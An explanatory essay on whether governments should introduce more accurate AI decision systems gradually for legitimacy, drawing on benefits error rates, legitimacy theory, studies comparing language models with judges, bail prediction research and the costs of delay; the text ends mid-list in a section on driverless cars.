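# Should public institutions introduce more accurate AI decision systems slowly for the sake of legitimacy?

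## What does it mean to introduce an accurate system slowly for the sake of legitimacy?

An AI decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or case, or advises the official who does. Public bodies increasingly use such systems to help determine who receives a benefit, a visa or a tax refund. As the systems improve, some make fewer mistakes than the officials they advise or replace, and governments must decide how quickly to introduce them. Some scholars and politicians want even a more accurate system introduced gradually, because a decision has to be rightfully made and accepted as well as correct. Others reply that delay leaves people living with errors that a better system would have avoided.

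Suppose an office that handles food-aid claims has a system that made fewer errors than its staff in tests. Its managers could switch to the system this month, or they could leave the staff in charge while they consult the public, try the system in one district, or ask the legislature for permission. Michigan is close to this position. In March 2026, the state's health department told senators that an AI tool now reads food-aid cases before the money goes out, whereas staff could check only a small number by hand. The department insists that its staff still make every decision, as States Newsroom reported in *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The state has reason to be careful because MiDAS, the system it built in 2013 to review unemployment claims, wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud.

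### What "more accurate" means

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match a stated standard of correctness. Someone has to choose that standard, and the choice matters because a benefits office can wrongly leave an entitled family without help or pay a family that does not qualify. A single accuracy figure treats these two errors as the same.

A more accurate system can still wrongly refuse more families. Suppose 1,000 families apply and 600 qualify. The staff wrongly refuse 60 and wrongly pay 40, which makes 100 errors and an accuracy of 90 percent. The system wrongly refuses 70 and wrongly pays 10, which makes 80 errors and an accuracy of 92 percent. If a wrong refusal is *w* times as bad as a wrong award, the staff's errors do 60*w* + 40 units of harm and the system's do 70*w* + 10, so the system does less harm only if *w* is below 3. Anyone who thinks refusing a hungry family is four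 times as bad as paying an unentitled one should therefore keep the staff, even though the system is more accurate.

The real figures for US food aid (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) raise the same problem. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national payment error rate at 10.62 percent for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. States with rates at or above 6 percent will have to pay between 5 and 15 percent of benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. But the rate does not cover refused applications (APHSA, *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER*, 2026). FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, points out that a state could refuse every applicant and have an error rate of zero. CBPP (2026), a budget think tank, argues that the new penalties, if anything, encourage states to lower their error rates by turning eligible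 people away.

A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers refusals and terminations. It was 43.81 percent nationally in fiscal 2024. FNS, the federal agency that oversees the programme, also counts a missing, late or badly worded notice as an error, so the total can include correct refusals. FRAC therefore goes too far in reading the rate as the share of people whom states wrongly refused or cut off. Neither measure gives the rate of wrongful refusals. Michigan's department says it will aim its tool at the cases most likely to produce a payment error, and the tool could do that very well without finding any eligible family that the office had turned down.

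Some decisions have no agreed right answer. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises Australian agencies on how to draft legislation, separates decisions that rest on objective criteria from those that call for judgement, such as whether a person has made "reasonable efforts". Whether a household's income falls below a limit is a matter of fact. For reasonable efforts, the obvious standard is agreement with experienced officials, but a system that scores well against it has learned to copy their decisions, including the errors it was bought to reduce.

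### Advising and deciding

"Switching" to the system can also mean either decision support, where the system advises and an official decides, or full automation, where the system's output takes effect without an official deciding the case. There are intermediate forms too. OPC's list of automated decision-making ranges from matching data and summarising a file to making the decision itself.

Legal rules often depend on whether a system supports an official's decision or makes the decision itself. In *Germany*, a survey of that country's rules, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) find few legal barriers to decision support and tight conditions on full automation. They also doubt that this distinction holds in practice, because officials who tend to trust software too much may stop using the judgement that the law gives them. Responding to a similar worry in a case about private lending, the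 European Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German company Schufa is itself an automated decision when a bank's refusal depends heavily on it, even though someone at the bank formally makes the decision. An office that describes its system as "only advice" may therefore be closer to full automation than it thinks.

### The right to decide, and people's belief in it

Legitimacy is an institution's right to decide and to expect compliance, whether or not people recognise that right. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the institution has that right, which researchers measure through surveys and behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe, while most philosophers treat it as a standard that power has to meet, though they disagree about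 what the standard requires. The benefits office can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A parliament can pass a law that lets software decide claims, and claimants can still detest it. An office can also run software with no legal basis for years before anyone objects.

Much of the argument for going slowly concerns whether people believe a system is legitimate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people care about a system's right to decide as well as its accuracy, so even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. Abiri's main evidence is that social media platforms gave far more people a way to speak and organise, yet the public still came to question why a few companies should set the rules. This is good evidence that usefulness does not guarantee acceptance. It is weaker evidence about a benefits office, which, unlike a platform,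 acts under a statute and answers to an elected government.

Political scientists have a finer way to sort these complaints, developed largely in debates about the European Union. David Easton described a political system as taking in citizens' demands and support and producing decisions. Fritz Scharpf drew on this to distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving people's problems well. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2010) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is efficient, open and accountable. Schmidt relates the three to Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people, adding government *with* the people for throughput.

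In the benefits office, input concerns who authorised software to decide claims. Throughput concerns how the office reached the decision, such as whether the claimant could supply missing facts, learn the reasons and appeal. It overlaps with procedural justice, the fairness of that process. Output concerns whether the right family received the right amount on time. The case for an accurate system is almost entirely about output, and the case for slowness is mostly about the other two, so the two sides often argue about different things.

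In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), Schmidt argues that good results can offset weak participation, and strong participation can offset poor results. Good process cannot make up for a lack of either, but a corrupt or biased process undermines both. Schmidt's example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over nepotism and abusive contracting, a scandal that overshadowed its achievements. If the same holds for a benefits office, accuracy might excuse a weak mandate but would not excuse treating claimants badly, and good consultation, as part of the process, would not save a system that gets claims wrong. This is a generalisation from EU politics, though, so it may not hold for public administration generally.

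### What "slowly" can mean

People who urge governments to go slowly may have different policies in mind. An office can wait, leaving its staff to decide every claim until the public seems ready or the technology has matured. It can introduce the system in stages, by place, type of case or degree of automation, and decide at each stage whether to continue. It can permanently limit the system to certain cases. Or it can hold off until a legislature passes a law or voters approve.

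German law combines the last two. Since 2017, the general act on administrative procedure has allowed full automation only where a legal provision permits it and the official would have had no discretion to choose between lawful outcomes. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found only a few uses in practice, such as notices for the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration. The rules for tax and social benefits are looser than the general act and let software decide unless something about the individual case calls for an official. Tax offices use a risk system to pick out odd returns for a person to check, and taxpayers can also request that check on the tax form.

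Delaying a better system causes harm through errors and waits that earlier use would have prevented. A policy of waiting allows all of this harm. A limit allows it only for the excluded cases, but may do so permanently. Under a requirement for legislation, the harm continues until the legislature acts, which can take a long time. In July 2023 a royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. More than three years later there was still none, and on 7 September 2026 a backbench bill, Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), proposed one. The government has meanwhile asked the Attorney-General to develop its own framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

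### Four positions

The best short reason to deploy an accurate system at once is that the alternative is the office as it actually runs. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai make this case in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), using the example of the US tax agency. In early 2022 the agency estimated that it still had as many as 35 million returns from the previous year to process, and it planned to hire up to 10,000 people to get through them. Coglianese and Lai add that public confidence in government was already low. Most claimants never meet the patient, well-rested official with whom a critic might compare the system.

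Introducing a system slowly can mean deploying it in stages. A mistake in one district is easier to find and reverse than the same mistake across a country, and people have time to see how the system treats them. Centre for Public Impact's *Waving the flag for legitimate AI in government* emphasizes the public's comfort with the pace of change and calls for open debate about risks along the way. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* argues that the worst result of hasty automation is the loss of trust in agencies, which outlasts any single faulty system. Catching mistakes early is a separate reason for stages, and would justify them even if nobody cared about legitimacy.

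Introducing a system slowly can mean waiting until someone with the power to authorise it has done so. On this view accuracy is not enough, because an office has no right to hand decisions to software without that permission. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) requires express legislative authority before a system makes a decision under an act. The law must also name a person, usually a minister or the head of an agency, who is responsible for what the system decides. The German rule serves a similar purpose by leaving the choice of suitable procedures to the legislature rather than to the office that would save money by automating.

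**One position is that certain decisions should never be automated.** *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) gives the strongest version of the argument, which is that some decisions trade one group's interests against another's, and no system, however capable, can supply a democratic mandate for that trade. Software that settled such questions would hide a choice of values behind apparent neutrality. The paper still supports using AI to lay out the options and identify winners and losers. Because this position concerns only certain kinds of decision, a person can hold it alongside any of the other three. For example, they could oppose ever letting software set the level of food aid but support letting it check incomes tomorrow. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues against the broader demand to keep AI out of bureaucracies altogether,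 because good design, such as automatic record-keeping, can make an office more transparent.

### What would have to be true

The argument for introducing an accurate system slowly for the sake of legitimacy holds only if the system is better than the staff by a defensible standard, introducing it quickly would damage legitimacy, and introducing it slowly would prevent that damage.

If the system is not better, the office should hold it back for that reason alone. If it is better, delaying it does harm, *C*. Let *D* be the damage from a fast launch and *s* the share of that damage that a slow launch prevents. Going slowly is then worthwhile only if *s* × *D* is greater than *C*. This condition fails if a fast launch does no damage (*D* is zero), or if the damage happens anyway (*s* is zero), in which case both harms occur. *C* and *D* are hard to compare because *C* consists of families wrongly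 refused and *D* of lost trust or authority, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other.

Whether speed does damage depends on which kind of legitimacy is at stake. If a statute says that an official must decide, even the first claim decided by software alone lacks legal authority, whatever the public thinks. Perceived legitimacy is an empirical matter, and the evidence is mixed. *Algorithmic decision-making in public e-services and its Influence on citizens' legitimacy perceptions* reports an experiment with 1,214 Germans that found no systematic difference in how people viewed a public body when an algorithm decided, though the researchers had expected one. This is evidence against the idea that automation itself offends people, but the experiment did not test speed, since no participant lived through a hurried launch.

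Introducing a system slowly does not by itself prevent illegitimate decisions, because delay neither enacts a law nor gives a refused claimant reasons. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) argue in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* that people come to see decisions by AI as legitimate chiefly when they receive a justification for them. An office could provide justifications from the first day of a fast launch, or still not provide them after five years of gradual introduction.

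## Are AI systems more accurate than the officials they would replace or advise?

Governments face a hard choice about timing only if the AI system makes fewer mistakes than their officials, and whether it does depends on the task. In a controlled test of applying law to a fixed set of documents, the best language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can read a file and write a reasoned decision) did better than US federal judges. The evidence that AI is more accurate is weaker for predicting what people will do, such as whether a defendant will return for trial. When an official makes the final decision, a good system has often changed the results very little.

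### Judges and language models on the same cases

The closest comparison builds on an experiment by the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann with 61 US federal judges. In their invented case, a woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. As the experiment presented the law, Kansas capped damages for such losses at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied, using another judge's findings, a memorandum from each side and the full text of the cited cases.

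Klerman and Spamann varied three things. First, the court sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, which favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, and Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. Second, the accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round, so the two tests always pointed to different states. Third, details such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs made either the injured woman or her friend more sympathetic.

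The judges gave the legally correct answer 52 percent of the time. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and ran each of the eight versions of the case 25 times. GPT-5 was right all 200 times. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5. Because all 200 runs concerned one dispute, they show that GPT-5 was consistent there but give little idea of how often it would err across a court's whole caseload.

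In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had earlier tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an experiment. A commander was appealing his conviction for supplying forces that attacked civilians. The experimenters varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the commander had shown remorse, which had no legal bearing on guilt. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the remorse, while the judges gave the precedent little weight and were more lenient when the commander was remorseful. When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and the judges upheld it 40 percent of the time.

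### When departing from the law may be good judging

Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o's strict adherence to precedent does not make it a better judge than the professionals. Ninety-one law students had also decided the war crimes appeal, and GPT-4o's decisions resembled the students' more than the judges'. If strict adherence were the test, the students would also be better judges than the professionals, which Posner and Saran find implausible. They draw on legal realism, the view that judges in practice look beyond the written rules to justice and policy. On this view, a judge who bends a rule may be sparing someone an absurd or unjust result, and this flexibility helps to keep public confidence in the courts.

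The car case may be an example. The law called for the damages cap in 46 percent of the judges' cases, but only 31 percent of the judges applied it. The judges had read a gruesome account of the woman's injuries and may have thought it wrong to leave her with a third of her damages. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. South Dakota's standard may also allow more than one answer. It directs a court to consider where the injury and the conduct occurred as well as where the people lived, and one judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were there.

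Legitimate discretion explains only part of the gap. In South Dakota, 26 of 48 judges chose the "wrong" state. Fourteen of the 26 said the two people lived in different states because the friend had moved after the accident. The test looks at where they lived when the accident happened, so this is a mistake on any theory of judging. If the other 12 were all exercising legitimate discretion, the judges' overall score would rise from 52 percent to 72 percent, still well short of GPT-5. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the experiment, since judges normally have clerks, colleagues and more than 50 minutes.

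The comparison with students is also weaker than it looks. Professional judges may be better than students overall, because they run trials and assess witnesses, but worse at applying a precedent to agreed facts. The judges in the war crimes case did not depart from precedent in any obviously wise way. They upheld the sympathetic commander's conviction more often when the precedent pointed towards overturning it, though with 31 judges this could be chance.

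Where the objection holds, it applies to officials who have discretion. South Dakota's test, for example, gives a judge several factors to weigh. But a claims officer who ignores the income limit for food aid has made an error, because the rule leaves the officer nothing to weigh.

### Newer models, nested exceptions and missing facts

Accuracy varies widely by model. On the car case, Posner and Saran found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the law in 92 percent of runs and OpenAI's o4-mini in 79 percent. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout did so in 50 percent, slightly worse than the judges. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming. A court that bought it based on the South Dakota results would have greatly overestimated its accuracy. The newest models also differed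 more from human judges. In the war crimes case, the average gap between a model's rate of upholding convictions and the judges' rate was 21 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 60 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Eligibility rules are often harder than the car case because they contain exceptions to exceptions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested leading models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". They work for a company that sells a competing product for turning rules into code, so they had an interest in finding faults. The models got all 43 scenarios right on the English-language requirement in UK immigration rules. On an invented set of safety rules with deeper exceptions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 right in March 2026. All seven errors were wrong refusals, and the model got none of those scenarios right in ten further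 attempts at each.

By April, the error rate of Claude Opus 4.6 on these rules had fallen from 10 percent to 1.5 percent, with no change to its name or version number. An office would welcome the improvement, but it would no longer be using the system it had tested. Rewriting the instructions was a poor fix for the original errors. One revised prompt cut the wrong refusals from seven to four but introduced 20 wrong approvals.

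AI systems made more errors because of incomplete files than because of complicated rules. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment insurance. Just over half left out a legally required fact, so the right answer was to ask for more information. Four leading systems were right on 84 to 90 percent of the complete cases. On the incomplete cases, they asked for more information only 15 percent of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied the claim outright 68 percent of the time.

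Telling the models to withhold a decision when facts were missing raised GPT 5.2's score on incomplete cases from 30 to 90 percent. Its score on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 percent, because it also withheld decisions on claims it could have decided. A more structured method, which listed every legal requirement, checked each one against the facts, and then reviewed the result, scored 89 percent on both kinds of case. These results show that a test made up only of complete files would overstate how well a system will do in a real office, where claimants routinely leave things out. They don't show whether the systems would do better than Colorado's adjudicators, because Afane and colleagues compared the systems only with one another.

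### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

A bail decision depends on a forecast of whether a defendant will return for trial or commit a crime in the meantime. The accuracy of these forecasts is hard to measure because the outcome is known only for defendants whom a judge released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, with the same age, charge and criminal record. The judge also sees them in court and may notice things the file leaves out. She jails 40 and releases 60, of whom 12 fail to return.

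1. A developer trains a model on the 60 known outcomes. The model learns that people with this file fail to return 20 percent of the time.
2. The developer applies that rate to the 40 people in jail and predicts that 8 of them would have failed to return.
3. The prediction is right if the judge's choice had nothing to do with risk. If she noticed real warning signs that the file omitted, the true number might be 20.
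4. The court's records fit both stories. Had all 100 gone free, the number who failed to return could have been anything from 12 to 52.

A developer who says the judge jailed 32 people needlessly is assuming that the judge saw nothing useful, which is the point in dispute.

Comparing judges with a model also raises an omitted payoffs problem, because a judge may jail someone for reasons other than the risk the model predicts. Sentencing normally takes account of punishment and deterrence, for example, so a long sentence for someone unlikely to reoffend need not be a mistake about risk.

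Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with both problems in a 2018 study of bail in New York, which became the best-known evidence that a model could beat judges. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, which left less room for other motives. Cases were also assigned to judges at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, let the model choose 20 of them to jail, and compare the outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the strict judge's 70. For defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what would have happened if they had been released.

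They estimated that their model could cut crime, which mostly meant failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), the judges were too ready to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to jail low-risk ones whose charge was serious. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of their error was inconsistency.

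These were simulations, and no court released anyone on the model's advice. In a later analysis of the same data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges only where they made such mistakes improved results. Whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one weighed jailing people unnecessarily against releasing people who then offended.

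### Risk scores in real courts

Most courts that use risk scores use much simpler tools than Kleinberg's model. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American score, adds up points for nine factors such as age and criminal history. Researchers often grade these tools by the chance that they rank someone who offends above someone who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A review of six pretrial tools found scores between 0.64 and 0.73, which is better than guessing but leaves many errors. In one study of cash bail, the PSA's recommendations were wrong about reoffending more often than the judges were, mainly because the PSA was too harsh.

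The first randomised trial of a risk score in court tested the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges who received its recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without it. A pooled analysis of 22 non-randomised studies found small falls in both imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced risk tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the trial deserves more weight.

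The trial's result is consistent with Kleinberg's because the PSA is a weaker tool than Kleinberg's model, and judges in the trial could ignore it. Together, the two studies suggest that a well-built model could improve bail decisions, but that the scores courts now use mostly have not improved them.

### Why good advice can leave decisions no better

Suppose each case has two possible answers, an official alone is right in 80 of 100 cases, a system is right in 90, and they disagree in 20. The system is then right in 15 of those disagreements and the official in 5. If the official takes the system's advice in 40 percent of disagreements, with no skill at telling good advice from bad, she corrects 6 errors, makes 2 new ones and is right in 84 cases. If she always takes the advice, she is right in 90. She can do better than that, up to a maximum of 95, only if she can spot some of the system's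 mistakes.

Let *a* be the number of cases where only the system is right and *b* the number where only the official is right. If the official rejects a share *r* of the good advice and a share *t* of the bad advice, the two together are more accurate than the system alone only when *t* × *b* is greater than *r* × *a*. Here *a* is three times *b*, so she must reject bad advice at more than three times the rate at which she rejects good advice. This gets harder as the system improves. With *a* at 19 and *b* at 1, the rate would have to be more than 19 times as high.

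Experiments suggest that people struggle to use accurate AI advice well. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman 2026) describes a study in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They scored 55.5 percent on their own and 53.9 percent with help from an AI that was right 86 percent of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time. People also misjudge how far to trust a system. In another experiment, people agreed with a model's answers 81 percent of the time after hearing that it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time after hearing that it was 60 percent accurate.

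Trusting an AI too much can do as much damage. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those given an AI that was 85 percent accurate chose candidates less well than those given one that was 75 percent accurate. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each candidate and seem to have stopped checking its advice. This is the most relevant result for a benefits office because the recruiters were doing something close to their normal work, while most of these studies gave members of the public small online tasks.

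Judges seem more inclined to ignore advice than to over-trust it. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, but it influenced judges less over time. When judges departed from its advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, which suggests that at least some departures reflected bias. Other departures are sound. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that a minority beat an algorithm. The better judges put more weight on violent charges and aggravating circumstances, while the worse ones jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted very little.

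The form of the advice matters too. A risk score can alert an official that something may be wrong with a case, but not show what to look for. In the food-aid office, a language model could instead flag that the wage on a pay slip differs from the wage a caseworker typed in. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates both approaches on federal audit data and estimates that reviewing cases by risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining scores with such flags. That estimate depends on an assumption that the model catches 80 percent of the errors visible in a file. It is more certain that an official can check a specific claim about a document in a few minutes but cannot check a score of 7 out of 10.

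### Do these systems fail by their own standard?

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make the broadest case against forecasting people's behaviour in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). Their target is any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then makes a decision about the person on that basis. Developers promote these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues examined eight consequential uses, including pretrial risk scores, and argue that the systems fail by those same measures. They make seven criticisms:

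- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Knowing that a defendant may miss a hearing does not tell a judge whether jail or a text-message reminder would work better.
- Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they predict a substitute. Pretrial tools usually predict arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol.
- The people in the training data may differ from the people the system later assesses.
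- Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Technical adjustments cannot fix the differences in error rates between groups.
- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the promised saving.
- People change their behaviour once they know what the system rewards.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system does no harm before anyone uses it. The courtroom evidence supports them on the tools that courts have adopted. It supports them less on what such tools could achieve, since Kleinberg's model predicted imperfectly but still outperformed the judges in simulation. Officials have to forecast too, and a judge who sets bail without a model faces most of the same difficulties.

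A language model that applies a rule to a file avoids the most serious criticisms of predictive systems. It does not have to predict whether a household's income in June was below the limit, because that is a fact about the past. There is also little gap between its finding and the decision, because the law determines what follows once the facts are settled. The result is also easier to contest, because a claimant can go through the rule and point to the step that is wrong. Posner warned in a lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. A reviewer can still test whether those reasons support the decision.

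Other criticisms carry over in a new form. An office that grades a model on agreement with past decisions is using agreement as a substitute for correctness, just as arrests are a substitute for crimes in a pretrial tool. The people and files in a test can differ from those the office handles, as Colorado's incomplete cases show. Claimants and their lawyers can also learn which wording succeeds. If an office asks a language model whether a claimant is likely to commit fraud, it is using the model to forecast, and all the criticisms of forecasting tools apply.

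### Decisions with a checkable answer and decisions without one

In the food-aid programme, state auditors check the payments made to a random sample of households each month. They review the files, interview the households again, gather new information and work out the correct payment. In fiscal 2024, they counted an error if the actual payment was off by more than $56. An office could audit its staff and its AI system in the same way to find out which was more accurate.

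The payment error rate misses wrongly refused families because it is based on a sample of households that receive benefits. The gap resembles the bail problem, but an office can fix it, because an auditor can still find out what a refused family's income was at the time, while no one can find out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court.

Even when a decision can be checked, a test has to check every part of it. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on insurance claims. They were right about whether to pay in 74 to 80 percent of cases, but right about both whether to pay and how much in 48 to 73 percent. A benefits office that tested only its yes-or-no decisions would miss many of the errors that matter to claimants.

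Decisions about income limits, deadlines, benefit calculations and residence periods can be checked for accuracy. Forecasts about bail, parole or fraud can be checked only in part, because outcomes are known only later and only for some people. Decisions are harder to check when their standards leave room for reasonable disagreement, such as whether a pay cut was "unreasonable" enough to justify leaving a job, how long a sentence should be, or which reading of an unclear statute is best.

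When a case has no agreed right answer, researchers cannot measure a judge's accuracy, but they can measure how much the advocate's skill affects the outcome. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 model set-ups as judges on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Other models argued each side. If the advocate's skill made no difference, each advocate would have won half the time. With the large proprietary models as judges, the strongest advocate beat the weakest 66 to 79 percent of the time, and with some smaller or open models the figure was above 85 percent. A judge should respond to good arguments, so a figure above half is not a fault in itself, and Suttle and Lillis did not run the same test on human judges. But it means that a claimant with a better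 lawyer, or a better AI to draft an appeal, could win where someone with the same case and a weaker advocate would lose.

An office can still measure how quickly a system handles such decisions and whether it treats similar cases alike, but it cannot honestly claim that the system gets more of them right.

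## What does delay cost, and who pays?

The cost of delaying a more accurate AI system depends on how many cases the office decides, how much better the system is, how badly an error hurts and how long the delay lasts. People also suffer from waiting, even when the decision they finally get is correct. Let *N* be the number of cases a year, *p* the officials' error rate, *q* the system's error rate, *h* the harm per error, *T* the years of delay and *W* the harm of the extra waiting. The delay cost is then

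*C* = *N* × (*p* − *q*) × *h* × *T* + *W*.

### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year, and its officials get 12 percent wrong while an AI system would get 7 percent wrong. Delaying the system by a year would then result in 5,000 avoidable errors, or about 14 a day.

That figure assumes full automation. If the system only advises officials, the gain depends on how often they follow its advice. Officials who follow it in 40 percent of disagreements, with no skill at telling good advice from bad, would get 10 percent of claims wrong. Delaying the advisory system would then leave 2,000 avoidable errors a year.

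The harm per error, *h*, is an average. Wrong refusals and wrong awards do different amounts of harm, so an office should calculate the harm from each separately and then add the results. *C* can then be negative, which means that delay reduces harm.

For simplicity, suppose every avoidable error is a wrong refusal, and the family loses 90 days of support before an appeal corrects it. Over a year's delay, families then lose 450,000 days of support. Suppose also that the system would cut the average wait for a decision from 40 days to 10, and that 60,000 of the claims come from entitled families. With the delay, those families wait an extra 1.8 million days in total. If the office later pays the money they missed, a day's wait is less harmful than a day of lost support. But even if it is only a quarter as harmful, the waiting does as much harm as the errors, so an office that counts only errors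 could miss half the harm from delay.

### India's courts

India's courts show how large a backlog can get. In July 2025 the Ministry of Law and Justice reported about 53.1 million pending cases across the Supreme Court, the high courts and the district courts. A year later the law minister put the total at 56.4 million, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). Of these, 80,660 had been in the high courts for more than 30 years. The district courts had another 81,275 that old, as Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* reported.

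While the backlog grew, the judiciary drew up rules to limit AI's role in judging. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft published for comment in June, would forbid any judgment, order or finding reached by an algorithm alone. A judge could treat a system's output on a legal question as advice but would have to evaluate the case independently. The draft would also ban scores that estimate whether a person will flee or reoffend, or whether they deserve bail, even as advice. Under the draft, these prohibitions are absolute and no authority could relax them.

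For other uses, however, the draft would require courts to look for AI tools that reduce delays, and anyone who refused or restricted a tool would have to record the reasons in writing. The permitted uses include transcription, translation, legal research, scheduling and finding defects in new filings. The Gujarat High Court's April policy is stricter because it also bars AI from drafting orders and judgments, according to ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026).

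The law minister attributed the backlog to complicated facts, the nature of the evidence, and the cooperation of lawyers, investigators, witnesses and litigants, so its size doesn't measure the harm these bans do. An AI judge could shorten only the time a case spends waiting for a judge once it is ready for decision, and the permitted tools might do more about the other causes of delay. The ban on risk scores may do little harm at present, since the scores that courts use elsewhere have mostly not improved decisions. But if a much better score appeared, the ban would do more harm until someone rewrote the regulations.

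Delay in court also moves losses from one side to the other. If a tenant is owed a deposit and the case takes ten years, the landlord can use the money for that time. A rule that makes cases take longer therefore helps some litigants, usually those who would lose.

### More staff or simpler rules

Governments can also shorten queues and reduce errors without faster software. Suppose the benefits office hires reviewers to take a second look at doubtful claims, and the officials' error rate falls from 12 to 9 percent. Delaying the system then leaves 2,000 avoidable errors a year instead of 5,000. Or suppose the legislature drops a complicated test of household assets, which cuts the officials' error rate to 8 percent and the system's to 5. Delay then leaves 3,000. Blaming delay for all 5,000 errors assumes that the government would otherwise do nothing.

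India's district courts show why this alternative is hard to rely on. In February 2026, 4,848 of their 25,894 judge posts were vacant, according to Governance Now's *More judges will not fix courts without better court work practices*, an opinion column. With 49.8 million cases pending, that leaves about 2,400 for each sitting judge. Filling every vacancy would cut this to about 1,900. The column argues that the courts must fill the posts, but that new judges would be joining courts with the same working practices that produced the backlog.

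According to the ministry, the number of district judges in post rose from 15,115 in 2013 to 21,122, but the courts still fell further behind last year. This suggests that a government with thousands of judicial vacancies should not assume it will fill them soon when it estimates the harm of keeping AI out. It does not prove that hiring fails, because the number of judges barely changed last year.

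A fair estimate compares the system with what the office will actually do without it. The estimate should include the reviewers if the government has funded them, but not if critics merely think it should, because claimants will then still face the 12 percent error rate. The office could also hire reviewers and use the system, since the reviewers could check its decisions.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-measured case of delay cost, because people count crashes and miles. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, modelled what would happen if regulators held the cars back until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their 500 scenarios:

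- Consumers can buy the cars in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver. By 2035 they are about 90 percent safer. They account for 80 percent of US driving after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070.
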